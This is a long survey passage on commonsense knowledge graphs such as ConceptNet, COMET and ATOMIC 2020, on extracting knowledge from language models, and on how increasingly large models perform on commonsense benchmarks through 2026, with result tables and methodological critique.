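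With the repair, the model scored 87.34 on FewRel with matching facts and 83.43 with random ones, a difference of 3.9 points. But ERNIE had scored slightly higher with matching facts, at 87.87. The difference was larger with the repair because random facts did worse than no facts at all, so the repair made wrong facts more harmful without making right ones more useful. On Open Entity the difference was only 0.4 points, less than the spread between runs. In a trial of 50 questions, the concepts raised ChatGPT's right answers from 44 to 46.

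*Knowledge Graph Fusion for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2022) also tested K-BERT and found a similar problem with noise. Adding facts lowered BERT's overall performance. Removing the less useful kinds of fact recovered a little of the loss, but even facts selected by hand brought no improvement.

### How much of the knowledge a model keeps

Fu and colleagues changed the facts during fine-tuning, when a system like ERNIE has already trained on many facts. If the model had stored them, random facts introduced later might do little damage. *What Has Been Enhanced in my Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model?* measured how much of that knowledge such a model keeps.

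The method compares two vectors for the same entity, one from the original model and one from the model after it trained on the facts. A small graph network learns to turn the first vector into the second, using only the vectors of the entity and its neighbours in the graph. If the new vector for "Lake Huron" depends on the vector for "Great Lakes", the model has probably learned the fact that links them. The method counts a fact as integrated if its attention weight is above 0.1.

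K-Adapter, which adds facts from Wikidata to RoBERTa, integrated 28.9% of its triples. It did best with pairs of entities linked only to each other (58.9%) and worst with entities that have many links (24.0%). It integrated almost no dates (below 0.01% for dates of birth and death), perhaps because language models handle numbers poorly.

The number of training sentences in which a fact appeared had almost no correlation with how strongly it was integrated (−0.0055, where 0 means none). About 90% of K-Adapter's training sentences matched facts that the model did not integrate, and dropping those sentences changed its score on Open Entity only from 75.94 to 75.95.

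The 28.9% figure is rough, because the cut-off of 0.1 is a choice and the method ignores the names of the relations. The method also detects only change, so it would count a fact that RoBERTa already knew as not integrated. Some of the remaining 71% may therefore be knowledge that the model didn't need to learn from the graph, which fits the data-driven view but is not a failure of the training.

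Even when a model learns facts, it may later forget them. In *Retentive or Forgetful?* (2023), researchers trained language models on one type of fact after another, for example people's native languages and then the makers of products. The models recalled each type best right after learning it, and their recall dropped sharply, sometimes to zero, once they learned the next. Repeating the whole cycle hardly helped. Looking facts up in a graph at test time avoids this problem, because the facts aren't stored in the model's weights.

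### Beyond multiple-choice common sense

Nearly all of the evidence on ConceptNet comes from CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, two multiple-choice tests that a language model can largely answer on its own. When a test contains a weak clue and the language model is already strong, training puts little pressure on a graph network to learn anything harder than counting. Graph networks may still be able to reason over facts, but scores on these two benchmarks are not evidence that they do.

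Later work with larger models gives mixed results. *Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that accuracy on commonsense questions sometimes improved even when the information drawn from the graph was irrelevant, similar to the results with random facts. On medical exam questions, however, changes to the graph change the answers. *KGRAG-Ex* (2025) removed single concepts, single edges and chains of three concepts from the retrieved facts, and found that removing a chain had the strongest effect in 57 of 128 cases.

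A graph's content matters most when a question asks for a specific fact that a model is unlikely to have stored. On WebQSP, a set of such questions, GPT-4.1 had an F1 score of 80.1 with a knowledge graph and 54.6 without one, according to *Deliberation on Priors* (2025). The content matters least for everyday facts, such as those about milk and dogs, because a language model has had many chances to learn them from text.

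## Language models as the source of commonsense knowledge (2019 to 2026)

If a language model has learned many everyday facts from text, people may not need to write those facts down for it, and could even use the model to do the writing. Researchers began to test this in 2019. They first measured how many of ConceptNet's facts a model could supply, then trained or prompted models to write new ones.

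### The fill-in probe

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, turned facts into sentences with a missing word and had pretrained language models fill the gap, without any fine-tuning. Their ConceptNet test used 11,458 English facts with 16 relations. For each fact, they found an Open Mind sentence that contained both concepts and hid the second one, producing items such as "Ravens can ____". Each model ranked about 21,000 words by their probability in the gap. Its score was the share of facts for which the hidden word came first, averaged over the relations.

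The table also gives scores for facts from Wikidata. The first row is for a rule that always gives the most frequent answer for a relation. ELMo and Transformer-XL are language models from about the same time as BERT.

| Model | ConceptNet facts | Wikidata facts |
|---|---|---|
| most frequent answer | 4.8% | 22.0% |
| Transformer-XL | 5.7% | 18.3% |
| ELMo | 6.2% | 7.1% |
| BERT-base | 15.6% | 31.1% |
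| BERT-large | 19.2% | 32.3% |

BERT-large found about one ConceptNet answer in five, four times as many as the simple rule. That is a poor result for a store of facts, but many of the answers marked wrong were true. For "Birds have ____", the expected word was "feathers", but BERT-large ranked "wings" first, at about 17% probability to 4% for "feathers". For "A pond is for ____", it chose "swimming" over "fish". Petroni and colleagues exclude from the ranking any other correct answers listed in their data, but ConceptNet has too many gaps to list them all. *Common Sense Beyond English* (2021) makes the same objection, noting that birds also have legs and eyes. On Wikidata relations with a single right answer, such as a country's capital, BERT-large scored 74.5%.

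The wording of the sentence also affects the score. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019) points out that a model may have stored a fact and still miss it because the sentence is a bad prompt, so the score is only a lower bound on what the model has learned. Petroni and colleagues accept this, having found that some wordings worked better than others for some relations. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) reports that using a varied set of prompts raised BERT's scores significantly.

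The probe also covers only one-word answers, because longer answers would have required extra settings that made the comparison less clear. It therefore leaves out much of ConceptNet's useful knowledge, such as the fact that a refrigerator is for keeping food from spoiling.

A model may answer correctly because certain words often appear together, without any grasp of the relation between them. Petroni and colleagues raise this possibility about BERT's results on facts about people. Cui and colleagues looked for links between related concepts inside a version of BERT with 144 attention heads, each of which computes its own attention weights. For 1,147 CommonsenseQA questions, they checked which word of the question had the largest weight for the right answer. Before any fine-tuning, the best head picked out the question concept 46.8% of the time, against 10.5% by chance. That gap is too large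 to come from choosing the luckiest of 144 heads, though the average head reached only 12.4%. Stronger links also went with higher accuracy on the questions. Some of the effect could still come from a head that favours nouns.

### COMET

A fill-in probe can only test facts that someone has already written. Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *COMET*, trained a language model to write new ones. They fine-tuned GPT on triples from ConceptNet or ATOMIC. The model receives the first concept and the relation, such as "take a nap" and "causes", and learns to write the second concept, "have energy". The loss covers only the words of the second concept:

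L = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the word at position t, and the sum runs over the words of the second concept. If the model gives "have" a probability of 0.5 and then gives "energy" 0.4, the loss is −log 0.2, or 1.61. GPT gets most of its vocabulary and background knowledge from pretraining, and it learns from the triples to express that knowledge as completed facts.

Bosselut and colleagues trained COMET on 100,000 ConceptNet triples with 34 relations. People accepted 91.7% of the triples it completed for the test set, compared with 83.5% for the same network without GPT's pretraining and 63.9% for the better of two recurrent networks.

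About 59% of the triples COMET completed were not in its training set. If human raters accepted every copied triple, and the rated sample had the same share of new triples, they must have accepted about 86% of the new ones. One new triple was (mango, IsA, fruit). The only training triple about mangoes was (mango, UsedFor, salsa), and the network without pretraining classed a mango as a spice, so COMET must have learned about mangoes from ordinary text. Some new triples were only shorter versions of training triples, such as a doctor who can "save life" instead of "save person life", and others were wrong, such as dust being found in a fridge.

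The test was also easy, because its 1,200 triples were the ones with the highest confidence scores in the dataset. On ATOMIC, people accepted 77.5% of COMET's single best answers and 86.2% of the triples written by people. When the model gave ten answers per question, the rate dropped to 56.5%.

A trained COMET can write a small graph for a situation that no existing graph covers. Bosselut, Le Bras and Choi (2019), in *Dynamic Neuro-Symbolic Knowledge Graph Construction for Zero-shot Commonsense Question Answering*, used a version trained on ATOMIC to answer SocialIQA's questions. One question is how Jesse would feel after dropping a friend at the airport. The program works as follows:

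1. COMET writes likely consequences of the situation, such as "Jesse wants to go home".
2. The program links every answer option to the situation and to each consequence.
3. COMET rates each link by how much the situation or consequence raises the option's probability.
4. The program combines the ratings over all paths and picks the best option, here "drained".

Without any training on SocialIQA's questions, this method scored 52.6%. COMET scored 49.0% when it rated the options without generating consequences first, and the larger GPT-2 model in the comparison scored 42.4%. RoBERTa-large scored 77.0% after training on the questions, so COMET's graphs were useful mainly when that training data was unavailable.

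### ATOMIC 2020 and what a graph should contain

COMET suggests that a graph no longer has to contain the fact a program needs, as long as it has enough good examples to teach a model to produce that fact. Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) argue in *COMET-ATOMIC 2020* that people will never write a graph that covers every situation, so researchers should judge a graph by what a model can learn from it.

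ATOMIC 2020 has 1.33 million triples and 23 relations. It combines the original ATOMIC, new contributions by paid workers and a small part of ConceptNet, 172,000 of its 3.4 million English triples. It leaves out RelatedTo, IsA, synonyms and other dictionary-like facts, partly because a language model can easily supply them. It also leaves out ConceptNet triples with a weight of 0.5 or less, which had proved unreliable. The largest new relations were ObjectUse, which includes unusual uses such as wearing a popcorn bucket as a hat, and HinderedBy, which records what could prevent an event, such as a cat allergy that stops someone from adopting a cat.

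Hwang and colleagues compared ATOMIC 2020 with the original ATOMIC, the common-sense part of ConceptNet, and TransOMCS, a graph of 18.5 million triples built automatically from web sentences. Workers rated 3,000 random triples from each graph. The researchers then trained GPT-2 and BART, a smaller language model, on each graph and had workers rate the triples the models completed. The first concept in each test triple had not occurred in training. The table shows the share of triples that workers accepted as always, often or sometimes true.

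| Graph | Triples in the graph | GPT-2, untrained | GPT-2, trained on the graph | BART, trained on the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC 2020 | 91.3% | 36.6% | 72.5% | 84.5% |
| ATOMIC | 88.5% | 38.3% | 64.1% | 83.1% |
| ConceptNet | 88.6% | 50.3% | 74.5% | 75.5% |
| TransOMCS | 41.7% | 28.7% | 26.9% | 23.8% |

Workers accepted 96.3% of ConceptNet's UsedFor triples but only 71.9% of its PartOf triples, a difference the overall figure doesn't show. COMET's score on ConceptNet is much lower in this study than the 91.7% in the earlier one, probably in part because the test concepts were new to the model.

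The graphs overlapped little. ATOMIC 2020 contained 47.8% of ConceptNet's triples, largely because it had imported them, while ConceptNet contained 8.9% of ATOMIC 2020's. TransOMCS, though many times larger than either, contained 7.6% of ConceptNet's. Only triples with nearly the same wording counted as matches, so these figures understate the overlap in meaning, but they support the claim that no existing graph comes close to covering common sense.

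After seeing a few examples, GPT-3 completed 73.0% of ATOMIC 2020's test triples acceptably. BART, which has about 1/400 as many weights but was trained on the graph, reached 84.5%. Hwang and colleagues take this as evidence that a carefully written graph is still valuable when very large models are available. However, the comparison favours BART, because GPT-3 had only a few examples to learn the raters' preferred kind of answer from.

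They also question whether the training adds much knowledge. Since the test concepts were not in the training triples, BART must have learned about them from ordinary text, and the triples may mainly have taught it to express that implicit knowledge. Their experiments do not separate this effect from the learning of new knowledge.

Hwang et al. (2021) conclude that people building knowledge graphs should focus on facts that language models are unlikely to produce by themselves. Without training on a knowledge graph, GPT-2 did better on ConceptNet's triples than on ATOMIC 2020's. It completed only 1.3% of 378 HinderedBy triples acceptably, against 85% for BART trained on ATOMIC 2020. The facts also have to be accurate, because training on the noisy TransOMCS made GPT-2 slightly worse.

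### Facts written for one question

GPT-3 made it possible to obtain facts without any training on triples. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, had it write facts about a question and then gave them to another model as text, in place of facts from a graph. The method has four steps:

1. People write five examples for each benchmark. Each one pairs a question with a statement that helps to answer it without giving the answer away. For the number of wings on a penguin, the statement is that birds have two wings and a penguin is a bird.
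2. GPT-3 reads the examples and a new question, and writes up to 20 statements about it.
3. The answering model tries the question once without a statement and once with each.
4. The program chooses the option that reaches the highest probability in any of these attempts.

In symbols, the score of option a is

score(a) = maxₘ p(a | qₘ)

where q₀ is the question alone and qₘ is the question with statement m in front of it. For instance, one CommonsenseQA question asks what a dog needs besides water and nourishment. The answering model chose "walked", with a probability of 0.55. After the statement "Dogs need attention and affection", it gave the right answer, "lots of attention", a probability of 0.91.

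The table gives accuracy on the CommonsenseQA development set for T5-11B without training on the benchmark, and for a version of UnifiedQA fine-tuned on it.

| Text added to the question | T5-11B, not fine-tuned | UnifiedQA, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| none | 39.9% | 85.2% |
| random sentences from GPT-3 | 21.8% | 85.4% |
| statements from GPT-3 | 47.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-3's own answers | 51.8% | 84.9% |

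The statements raised T5-11B's score by 7.4 points but made no real difference to the fine-tuned model, which did equally well with random sentences. GPT-3 scored 71.6% when it answered the questions itself, far above T5-11B with GPT-3's statements.

The method did better on benchmarks that were not written from ConceptNet. On NumerSense, which asks for missing numbers in sentences such as the one about penguins, it raised T5-11B's test score from 64.1% to 72.5%, while sentences retrieved from Wikipedia and a collection of general facts raised it only to 65.1%. On QASC, a set of school-science questions, it raised a fine-tuned model's score from 76.7% to 80.3%. On QASC's development questions, T5-11B scored 48.2% alone, 58.3% with GPT-3's statements and 76.9% with the two checked facts that people had used to write each question, though those two facts together contain the full answer.

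Experts examined statements that had changed T5-11B's answer on NumerSense or QASC, up to 50 from each. They judged 83% to be factually correct, 72% to be helpful and 13% to be harmful. Most of the harmful statements that led the model to a wrong answer were false. A graph can be checked in advance, but these statements are generated only when the model needs them. Their quality also depends on the size of the model that generates them. On NumerSense, statements from the largest GPT-3 improved T5-11B's score by 10.5%, those from a version with 6.7 billion weights by 5.0%, and those from versions with 1.3 billion or fewer by no significant amount.

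### Symbolic knowledge distillation

*Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (West, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2021) used GPT-3 to write a permanent graph that people could check. In ordinary knowledge distillation, a small model (the student) learns to imitate the output probabilities of a large one (the teacher). Here the student learns from triples that the teacher has written, which people can read and filter before training.

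West and colleagues started with 100 events from ATOMIC 2020, such as "X looks at flowers", and showed GPT-3 ten of them at a time as examples. GPT-3 wrote 165,000 new events, compared with 6,200 in the human-written graph. For each event and each of seven relations about causes and effects, a smaller version of GPT-3 wrote ten continuations. This produced 6.46 million triples after duplicates were removed, at a total cost of about $6,000. They estimate that the 609,000 comparable triples in ATOMIC 2020 cost about $40,000, or 60 times as much per triple.

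GPT-3's triples were less reliable, however. Workers accepted 78.5% of them and 86.8% of the human ones. To filter them, West and colleagues collected human judgments on 10,000 triples and trained RoBERTa-large on most of these as a critic that predicts whether people would accept a triple. The result is a stricter teacher:

P(x) ∝ P_GPT-3(x) · A(x)

A(x) is 1 if the critic accepts triple x and 0 if it rejects it, so the formula deletes the rejected triples. The critic rejected contradictions, such as a person wearing his shirt because he can't find it, and events that make little sense, such as having a fire in the bath.

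| Graph | Triples | Accepted by people | Accepted from GPT-2 after training on the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| written by people (ATOMIC 2020) | 0.6 million | 86.8% | 81.5% |
| written by GPT-3 | 6.5 million | 78.5% | 78.4% |
| written by GPT-3, moderate filter | 4.4 million | 91.5% | 82.9% |
| written by GPT-3, strict filter | 2.5 million | 96.4% | 87.5% |

The strictest filter left a graph four times the size of the human one and more accurate, but it also discarded more than half of the acceptable triples in GPT-3's full graph, keeping only 2.4 million of about 5.1 million. The student trained on this smaller graph still did best. It scored 87.5%, compared with 73.3% on the same task for GPT-3, which has a hundred times as many weights. West and colleagues suggest that training may average out some of GPT-3's mistakes and that the student benefits from specialising in one kind of knowledge.

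The experiment shows that people could mostly judge triples instead of writing them, at least for these seven relations. It does not cover the facts about objects and places that make up much of ConceptNet's common sense. Raters judged only whether a triple was acceptable, so a graph can score well with facts that any large model would already produce, the kind Hwang and colleagues had advised against collecting.

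### Graphs extracted from newer models

Newer models have made this kind of extraction much cheaper. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) describes a graph of 100 million triples about 6.1 million entities, all generated by GPT-4.1. A program prompted the model for facts about the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then for facts about the entities in those facts, and repeated this to a depth of ten steps. The run took 18 days and cost $14,136, or about a seventh as much per triple as extraction from GPT-3.

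In a check of random triples, 75.5% were rated true, 5.0% plausible and 19.5% false, which implies nearly 20 million false statements in the graph. The facts are encyclopedic, so these figures do not show how accurate GPT-4.1 would be on commonsense topics such as milk and refrigerators. The graph has 381,000 relations even after the program merged similar ones, whereas ConceptNet has a few dozen. Users therefore can't easily predict which relation name a fact will be stored under. Such a graph is better suited to studying what a model has stored, errors included, than to serving as a reference.

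Common sense also differs between countries, and ConceptNet's volunteers wrote down only part of it. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to write everyday if-then facts about China, Egypt, England, Indonesia and Japan, on topics such as food, weddings and family life. GPT-4o wrote initial facts, filled in the steps between two actions, and then wrote what would happen next. They did this in English and in each country's own language, and kept 37,363 triples in English and 16,709 in the other languages.

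Two native raters per country checked samples for correctness, for whether a fact was specific to the country, and for whether chains of facts made sense:

| Country and language of the graph | Correct | Specific to the country | Coherent chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, English | 96.6% | 40.0% | 82.9% |
| China, English | 86.9% | 80.8% | 70.2% |
| China, Chinese | 85.2% | 59.1% | 59.9% |
| Egypt, English | 89.2% | 56.9% | 96.1% |
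| Egypt, Arabic | 82.8% | 13.4% | 89.9% |
| Japan, English | 88.3% | 72.7% | 42.9% |
| Japan, Japanese | 83.4% | 55.9% | 63.9% |
| Indonesia, English | 81.0% | 40.0% | 72.2% |
| Indonesia, Indonesian | 70.7% | 42.1% | 73.9% |

Most facts were correct, but many would be true almost anywhere. GPT-4o usually did better in English than in the local language. Tonga and colleagues attribute this to the smaller amount of training text in other languages.

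They then gave the facts to 12 smaller models as they answered multiple-choice questions about Indonesian and Arab culture. On the Indonesian questions, the average gain was about one point. On the Arab questions, the average change ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 0.4, depending on which facts the models received. Some individual models changed much more. Facts in Arabic raised Qwen2.5-7B from 49.3% to 59.6% but lowered an instruction-tuned Llama model from 49.3% to 37.2%.

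The graph was more useful for writing stories. Native raters scored short English stories by three small models on a scale from 1 to 10, and adding a chain of facts raised the score for cultural relevance in all nine combinations of model and country. For example, Llama's stories about Egypt rose from 6.3 to 8.7. A chain of events gives a story a plot, but a multiple-choice question may need a particular fact that the graph lacks. Tonga and colleagues did not test systematically for stereotypes, and they advise against using the graph in production without weighing such risks.

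All these programs need their topics or relations chosen in advance. *DecompressionLM* (Hong and You, 2026) names only a field, such as US law, and asks the model for related concepts. It draws 8,192 short lists, spread evenly over the model's possible outputs, and links concepts that follow one another in a list. The links have no relation names, so they show only association, much like ConceptNet's RelatedTo edges.

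Hong and You checked 200 legal concepts from each of 21 small models against a large database of US court documents. On average, 27.8% of a model's concepts did not appear there (range 12.1% to 56.8%), and models that ranked higher on a law benchmark tended to have fewer missing concepts. Appearing in a court document shows only that a concept exists, not that the model's links are right.

The graphs serve mainly to detect damage from compression, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory. Before compression, Qwen2.5-7B produced 384 legal concepts. One method of compressing it to four bits per weight reduced that number to 55, while another raised it to 1,052.

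## How far larger models went without a graph (2020 to 2026)

A language model that can write everyday facts may also be able to answer everyday questions without a knowledge graph. From 2020, researchers tested this with increasingly large models. The results bear on an old disagreement about how to build intelligent machines, which grew sharper as language models grew.

### The bitter lesson and its critics

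Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made the data-driven case in a short essay, "The Bitter Lesson" (2019). He described the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the subject into programs, which helped for a while, but then progress levelled off and programs that used general methods and far more computation overtook them. The general methods he meant were searching through many possibilities and learning from data, which both keep improving as computers get cheaper. He called the lesson bitter because researchers want their own insight to matter.

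Sutton did not discuss ConceptNet, but his argument implies that a graph will help a weak model but stop helping once the model is strong. Language models fit the argument imperfectly, since people wrote their training text, but they don't require the extra work of choosing relations and entering facts one by one.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in "The Next Decade in AI" (2020) that larger networks and more data would not be enough to make AI robust. He wanted hybrid systems that combine neural networks with symbols and rules, and that reason over a large store of explicit knowledge, much of it abstract and causal.

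Marcus then wrote "Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI" (2023) with Douglas Lenat, the founder of Cyc. They objected that language models produce plausible text that isn't necessarily correct, and that nobody can trace how a model arrived at it. In a system like Cyc, a program called an inference engine does the deduction, and a person can follow every step and look up the source of every fact. Correcting a wrong fact also changes the conclusions that rest on it.

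Lenat and Marcus recommended combining a language model with a system like Cyc, rather than a graph like ConceptNet. They said knowledge graphs gain speed by giving up most of what a full logic can express, such as conditions. But they admitted that deduction in a richer logic is far too slow without special shortcuts, which Cyc's engineers had spent decades building.

The dispute is over whether scale supplies everyday facts, such as that milk spoils in the warm, and whether it also supplies reliable inference from them, such as concluding that Anna should put the milk away before she goes out for the afternoon. Sutton's argument implies that more computation will bring both. Marcus and Lenat's case depends mostly on inference, so a model that had nearly all the facts in ConceptNet but reasoned from them unreliably would still support it.

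### Scores without a graph

*UnifiedQA* (2020) describes a version of T5 with 11 billion weights, trained on many question sets in four formats: finding the answer in a passage, writing a free answer, multiple choice, and yes or no. After further training on CommonsenseQA, it scored 79.1% on the official test. On the same test, RoBERTa-large scored 72.1% by itself and 76.2% with Graph Soft Counter, the edge-counting network. Wang and colleagues, who built the counter, point out that UnifiedQA is 30 times larger and had much more text in pretraining. But even without a giant model, a vote among several ALBERT models, none with a graph, scored 76.5%, slightly above RoBERTa-large with the counter.

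Plain T5 of the same size scored 78.1% after training on CommonsenseQA, so training on other question sets added only one point. That extra training helped much more when the model had not trained on CommonsenseQA. UnifiedQA scored 76.2% in that case, the same as the counter, but probably on the development set, where scores run higher.

In the same experiment, T5's score depended heavily on the format of its training questions. It scored 75.9% after training only on multiple-choice sets, 62.8% after passage questions and 20.8% after yes-or-no questions. Guessing on the test would give 20%. All three versions started from the same pretrained weights, so they had learned much the same everyday facts. The version trained on yes-or-no questions probably kept answering yes or no.

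Still larger models needed only a few solved examples in the prompt, with no training on question sets. *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning* had already reported 71.6% for GPT-3 prompted this way. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) tested several model families at different sizes, with examples that gave only the answer and with examples that reasoned step by step. The scores below are probably for the development set, because the official test's answers are hidden.

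| Model | Weights | Answer only | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 19.0% | 20.3% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 53.6% | 57.9% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 19.8% | 24.9% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 65.4% | 68.1% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 78.1% | 79.9% |
| GPT-3, 2022 version | 6.7 billion | 19.0% | 24.0% |
| GPT-3, 2022 version | 175 billion | 79.5% | 73.5% |

Within each model family, scores rise steeply with size, starting near chance. New knowledge can't explain the whole rise, since the much smaller RoBERTa-large had scored 45.0% with no training questions and no examples. Small models seem to be bad at using examples in a prompt, whatever facts they have learned. Size isn't the only factor, because PaLM with 62 billion weights beat a LaMDA model more than twice as large.

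Reasoning step by step raised the largest PaLM's score on CommonsenseQA by 1.8 points and lowered GPT-3's by 6.0. On a set of mathematical word problems, the same technique raised PaLM's score from 17.9% to 56.9%. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), which compared 14 models on 20 datasets, found large gains mainly in mathematics and logic. A typical CommonsenseQA question requires the right fact and very little deduction, so extra steps help little.

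The next table shows the scores up to 2026. For these results, only the first three models were trained on CommonsenseQA's own questions, and only the second used a graph.

| Model | Score | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 72.1% | official test |
| RoBERTa-large with Graph Soft Counter | 76.2% | official test |
| UnifiedQA | 79.1% | official test |
| PaLM, step by step | 79.9% | probably the development set |
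| GPT-4, early 2024 version | 84.3% | about 115 from the development set |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 86.5% each | 200 from the development set |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning | 90.5% | the same 200 |

The 2026 scores are from *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which tested 25 model configurations on 36 datasets. Qwen3.8-27B is an open model with 27 billion weights, about a twentieth as many as the largest PaLM. It scored 84.5% when it answered immediately and 90.5% when it reasoned first.

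Duan and colleagues then trained a copy of it to immediately give the answers the original reached after reasoning. They used no official answers, no graph and no stronger model. The copy scored 91.0%, the highest of any system they tested. Since this training added no outside facts, most of the knowledge needed for the extra 13 questions must already have been in the weights.

### Why CommonsenseQA can no longer rank the best models

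With only 200 questions, a score near 87% has a margin of error of almost five points, so the nine-question gap between GPT-6 (86.5%) and the best system (91.0%) may be chance. Testing on all 1,221 development questions would narrow the margin to about two points, but it would not solve the deeper problem that people often disagree with the official answers.

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024), in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, compared the official answers to 125 development questions with human ratings. Five people rated each answer option without seeing the others, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). In 28 of the questions (22.4%), the option with the highest average rating was not the official answer. The most common faults in these questions were ambiguity and options that did not fit the wording.

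The 22.4% probably overstates the share of wrong labels. Official answers had an average rating of 4.23 and the top-rated options 4.33, so in many cases the official answer was probably only slightly behind. A second task gives a better estimate because people saw all five options together and chose the best. The majority choice matched the official answer 87.4% of the time, close to the 88.9% that Talmor and colleagues measured for people in 2018. Most people would therefore not choose roughly one official answer in eight, although some of them may have been mistaken.

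Palta and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with people on the two groups of questions:

| | Top-rated option is the official answer | Top-rated option is another one | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| people | 92.6% | 70.4% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4 | 92.0% | 59.3% | 84.3% |

In early 2024, GPT-4 already did as well as people on the questions without this problem. It trailed them only on the doubtful questions, by about three answers out of 27. A higher score on those questions would in any case be a poor sign of common sense.

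A model can still score above 88.9% by learning patterns specific to the benchmark. It can learn from thousands of training questions which of two reasonable answers the question writers tend to prefer, and it can use a graph to identify which option they invented. This may be why a single KEAR model scored higher on the development set in 2021 than GPT-6 did in 2026.

Newer models may also have been trained on the answers. CommonsenseQA's training and development questions have been public for years, so pretraining data could easily include them. If GPT-4 had memorised the development set, though, it should have reproduced the doubtful labels too, and it matched only 59.3% of them. This is weak evidence against memorisation because so few questions have doubtful labels, and it does not cover models released after GPT-4.

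*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) used a language model to check the whole validation set of HellaSwag, another commonsense benchmark, and compared some of the results with human judgments. It found that 85.1% of the questions had wrong options with utterly implausible wording. The correct endings came from real texts, but a 2018 GPT model wrote many of the wrong ones, so a modern model can often choose the ending that reads like normal English. GPT-6 Luna scored 95.5% on 200 HellaSwag questions.

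### Tests of inference

The results of Duan and colleagues on WinoGrande, the set of pronoun puzzles, help separate facts from inference. The puzzles mention familiar things, and the difficulty is working out who or what a blank refers to. The table shows accuracy for immediate answers and for answers after reasoning.

| Model | CommonsenseQA | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 75.0% → 78.5% | 56.0% → 80.5% |
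| Qwen3.8-27B | 84.5% → 90.5% | 73.5% → 92.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.0% → 85.5% | 68.5% → 91.0% |

Reasoning added 3.5 to 10.5 points on CommonsenseQA and 19 to 24.5 points on WinoGrande. Its gains on commonsense tests were small in earlier years, and they probably grew because developers now train models to reason instead of only showing them examples of reasoning. The improvement came from more computation per question, without explicit facts or rules, as Sutton's argument would predict.

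Other recent tests use questions that look easier than they are. One question in *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) asks whether to walk or drive to a rental agency across the street to return a car. A model that considers only the short distance recommends walking. The test has 100 such questions in 20 categories. Tang asked eight models each question several times and measured how often each model answered correctly and how many questions it got right every time.

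Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking did best, answering correctly 80.3% of the time, but it got only 74.0% of the questions right in every run. GPT-5.4 scored 74.0% with thinking and 70.7% without, and GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 39.7%. Thinking raised scores by about three points overall but lowered them in some categories. On questions about simple physics, GPT-5.4 scored 26.7 points lower with thinking, a difference of only about four answers out of 15.

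Tang concludes that the models have the necessary knowledge but fail to apply it because a more common pattern (short distance, so walk) overrides it. This is plausible, since it is hard to imagine a 2026 model not knowing that returning a car involves bringing it. But the study did not test the models on those facts separately. It also did not measure human performance, so the three questions that every model failed could be badly worded. The paper also describes ten runs per question but reports 300 answers per model, which would be three runs. With ten runs, the share of questions a model answered correctly every time would probably be lower.

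A graph of simple triples would not obviously help with the rental car question. No single relation between "car" and "rental agency" answers it, and the model has to notice that the car itself must make the trip.

Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner (2026) test reasoning about causes in *CommonWhy*, using 15,000 questions about real people, places and events. One question is why the German politician Katarina Barley would not need a visa to attend the 2024 Champions League final in London. To build the questions, they had GPT-5.1 propose general rules about causes, such as when a traveller needs no visa, and kept the rules that two people both accepted. A program then filled in the rules with names and facts from Wikidata. Many questions have several right answers, and GPT-4o judged whether a model's explanation matched one of them.

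| Model | Well-documented subjects | Obscure subjects |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 68.5% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5% | 57.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 43.8% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | 43.4% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.6% | 40.9% |

Both halves use the same rules, so the difference between the columns shows the effect of obscure facts. The drop is at most 4.2 points, and for o3 and DeepSeek it could be due to chance. Missing facts about obscure subjects therefore explain only a small part of the errors. The rest could come from faulty inference, gaps in knowledge about well-documented subjects, or true explanations missing from the list of accepted answers. Answers counted as correct often included false statements too, and did so more frequently for obscure subjects.

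A method that checked GPT-5.1's answers against Wikidata raised its score by 1.8 points on well-documented subjects but lowered it by 0.9 points on obscure ones, where outside facts should have helped most.

Some everyday facts also depend on where people live. Palta and colleagues recruited their raters in the United States, so their ceiling reflects American common sense. *Susu Box or Piggy Bank* (Acquaye, An and Rudinger, 2024) had people in Ghana and the United States write and rate answers to everyday questions. The English-language models it tested tended to favour the American answers and did better on questions set in the United States, even when the question named the country. A larger model trained on the same mixture of text may well have the same bias, because the limit depends on what people have written as well as on how much a model can store.

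### The two predictions in December 2026

On everyday facts, the evidence strongly favours Sutton's side. Models that were not deliberately trained on ConceptNet's triples answer questions based on ConceptNet about as well as people do. A written collection of facts could still be useful for minor exceptions, such as obscure subjects and cultures with less text.

Marcus was too pessimistic about how much larger models and more training would improve inference. GPT-5.4 scored 31 points higher than GPT-4o on BrainBench, and reasoning raised the WinoGrande scores of small open models to about 80% or 90%. Developers got these gains without adding an inference engine or a store of rules. Models released later in 2026 handle far longer chains of reasoning than the ones Tang and Toroghi tested, so the BrainBench and CommonWhy scores are probably out of date.

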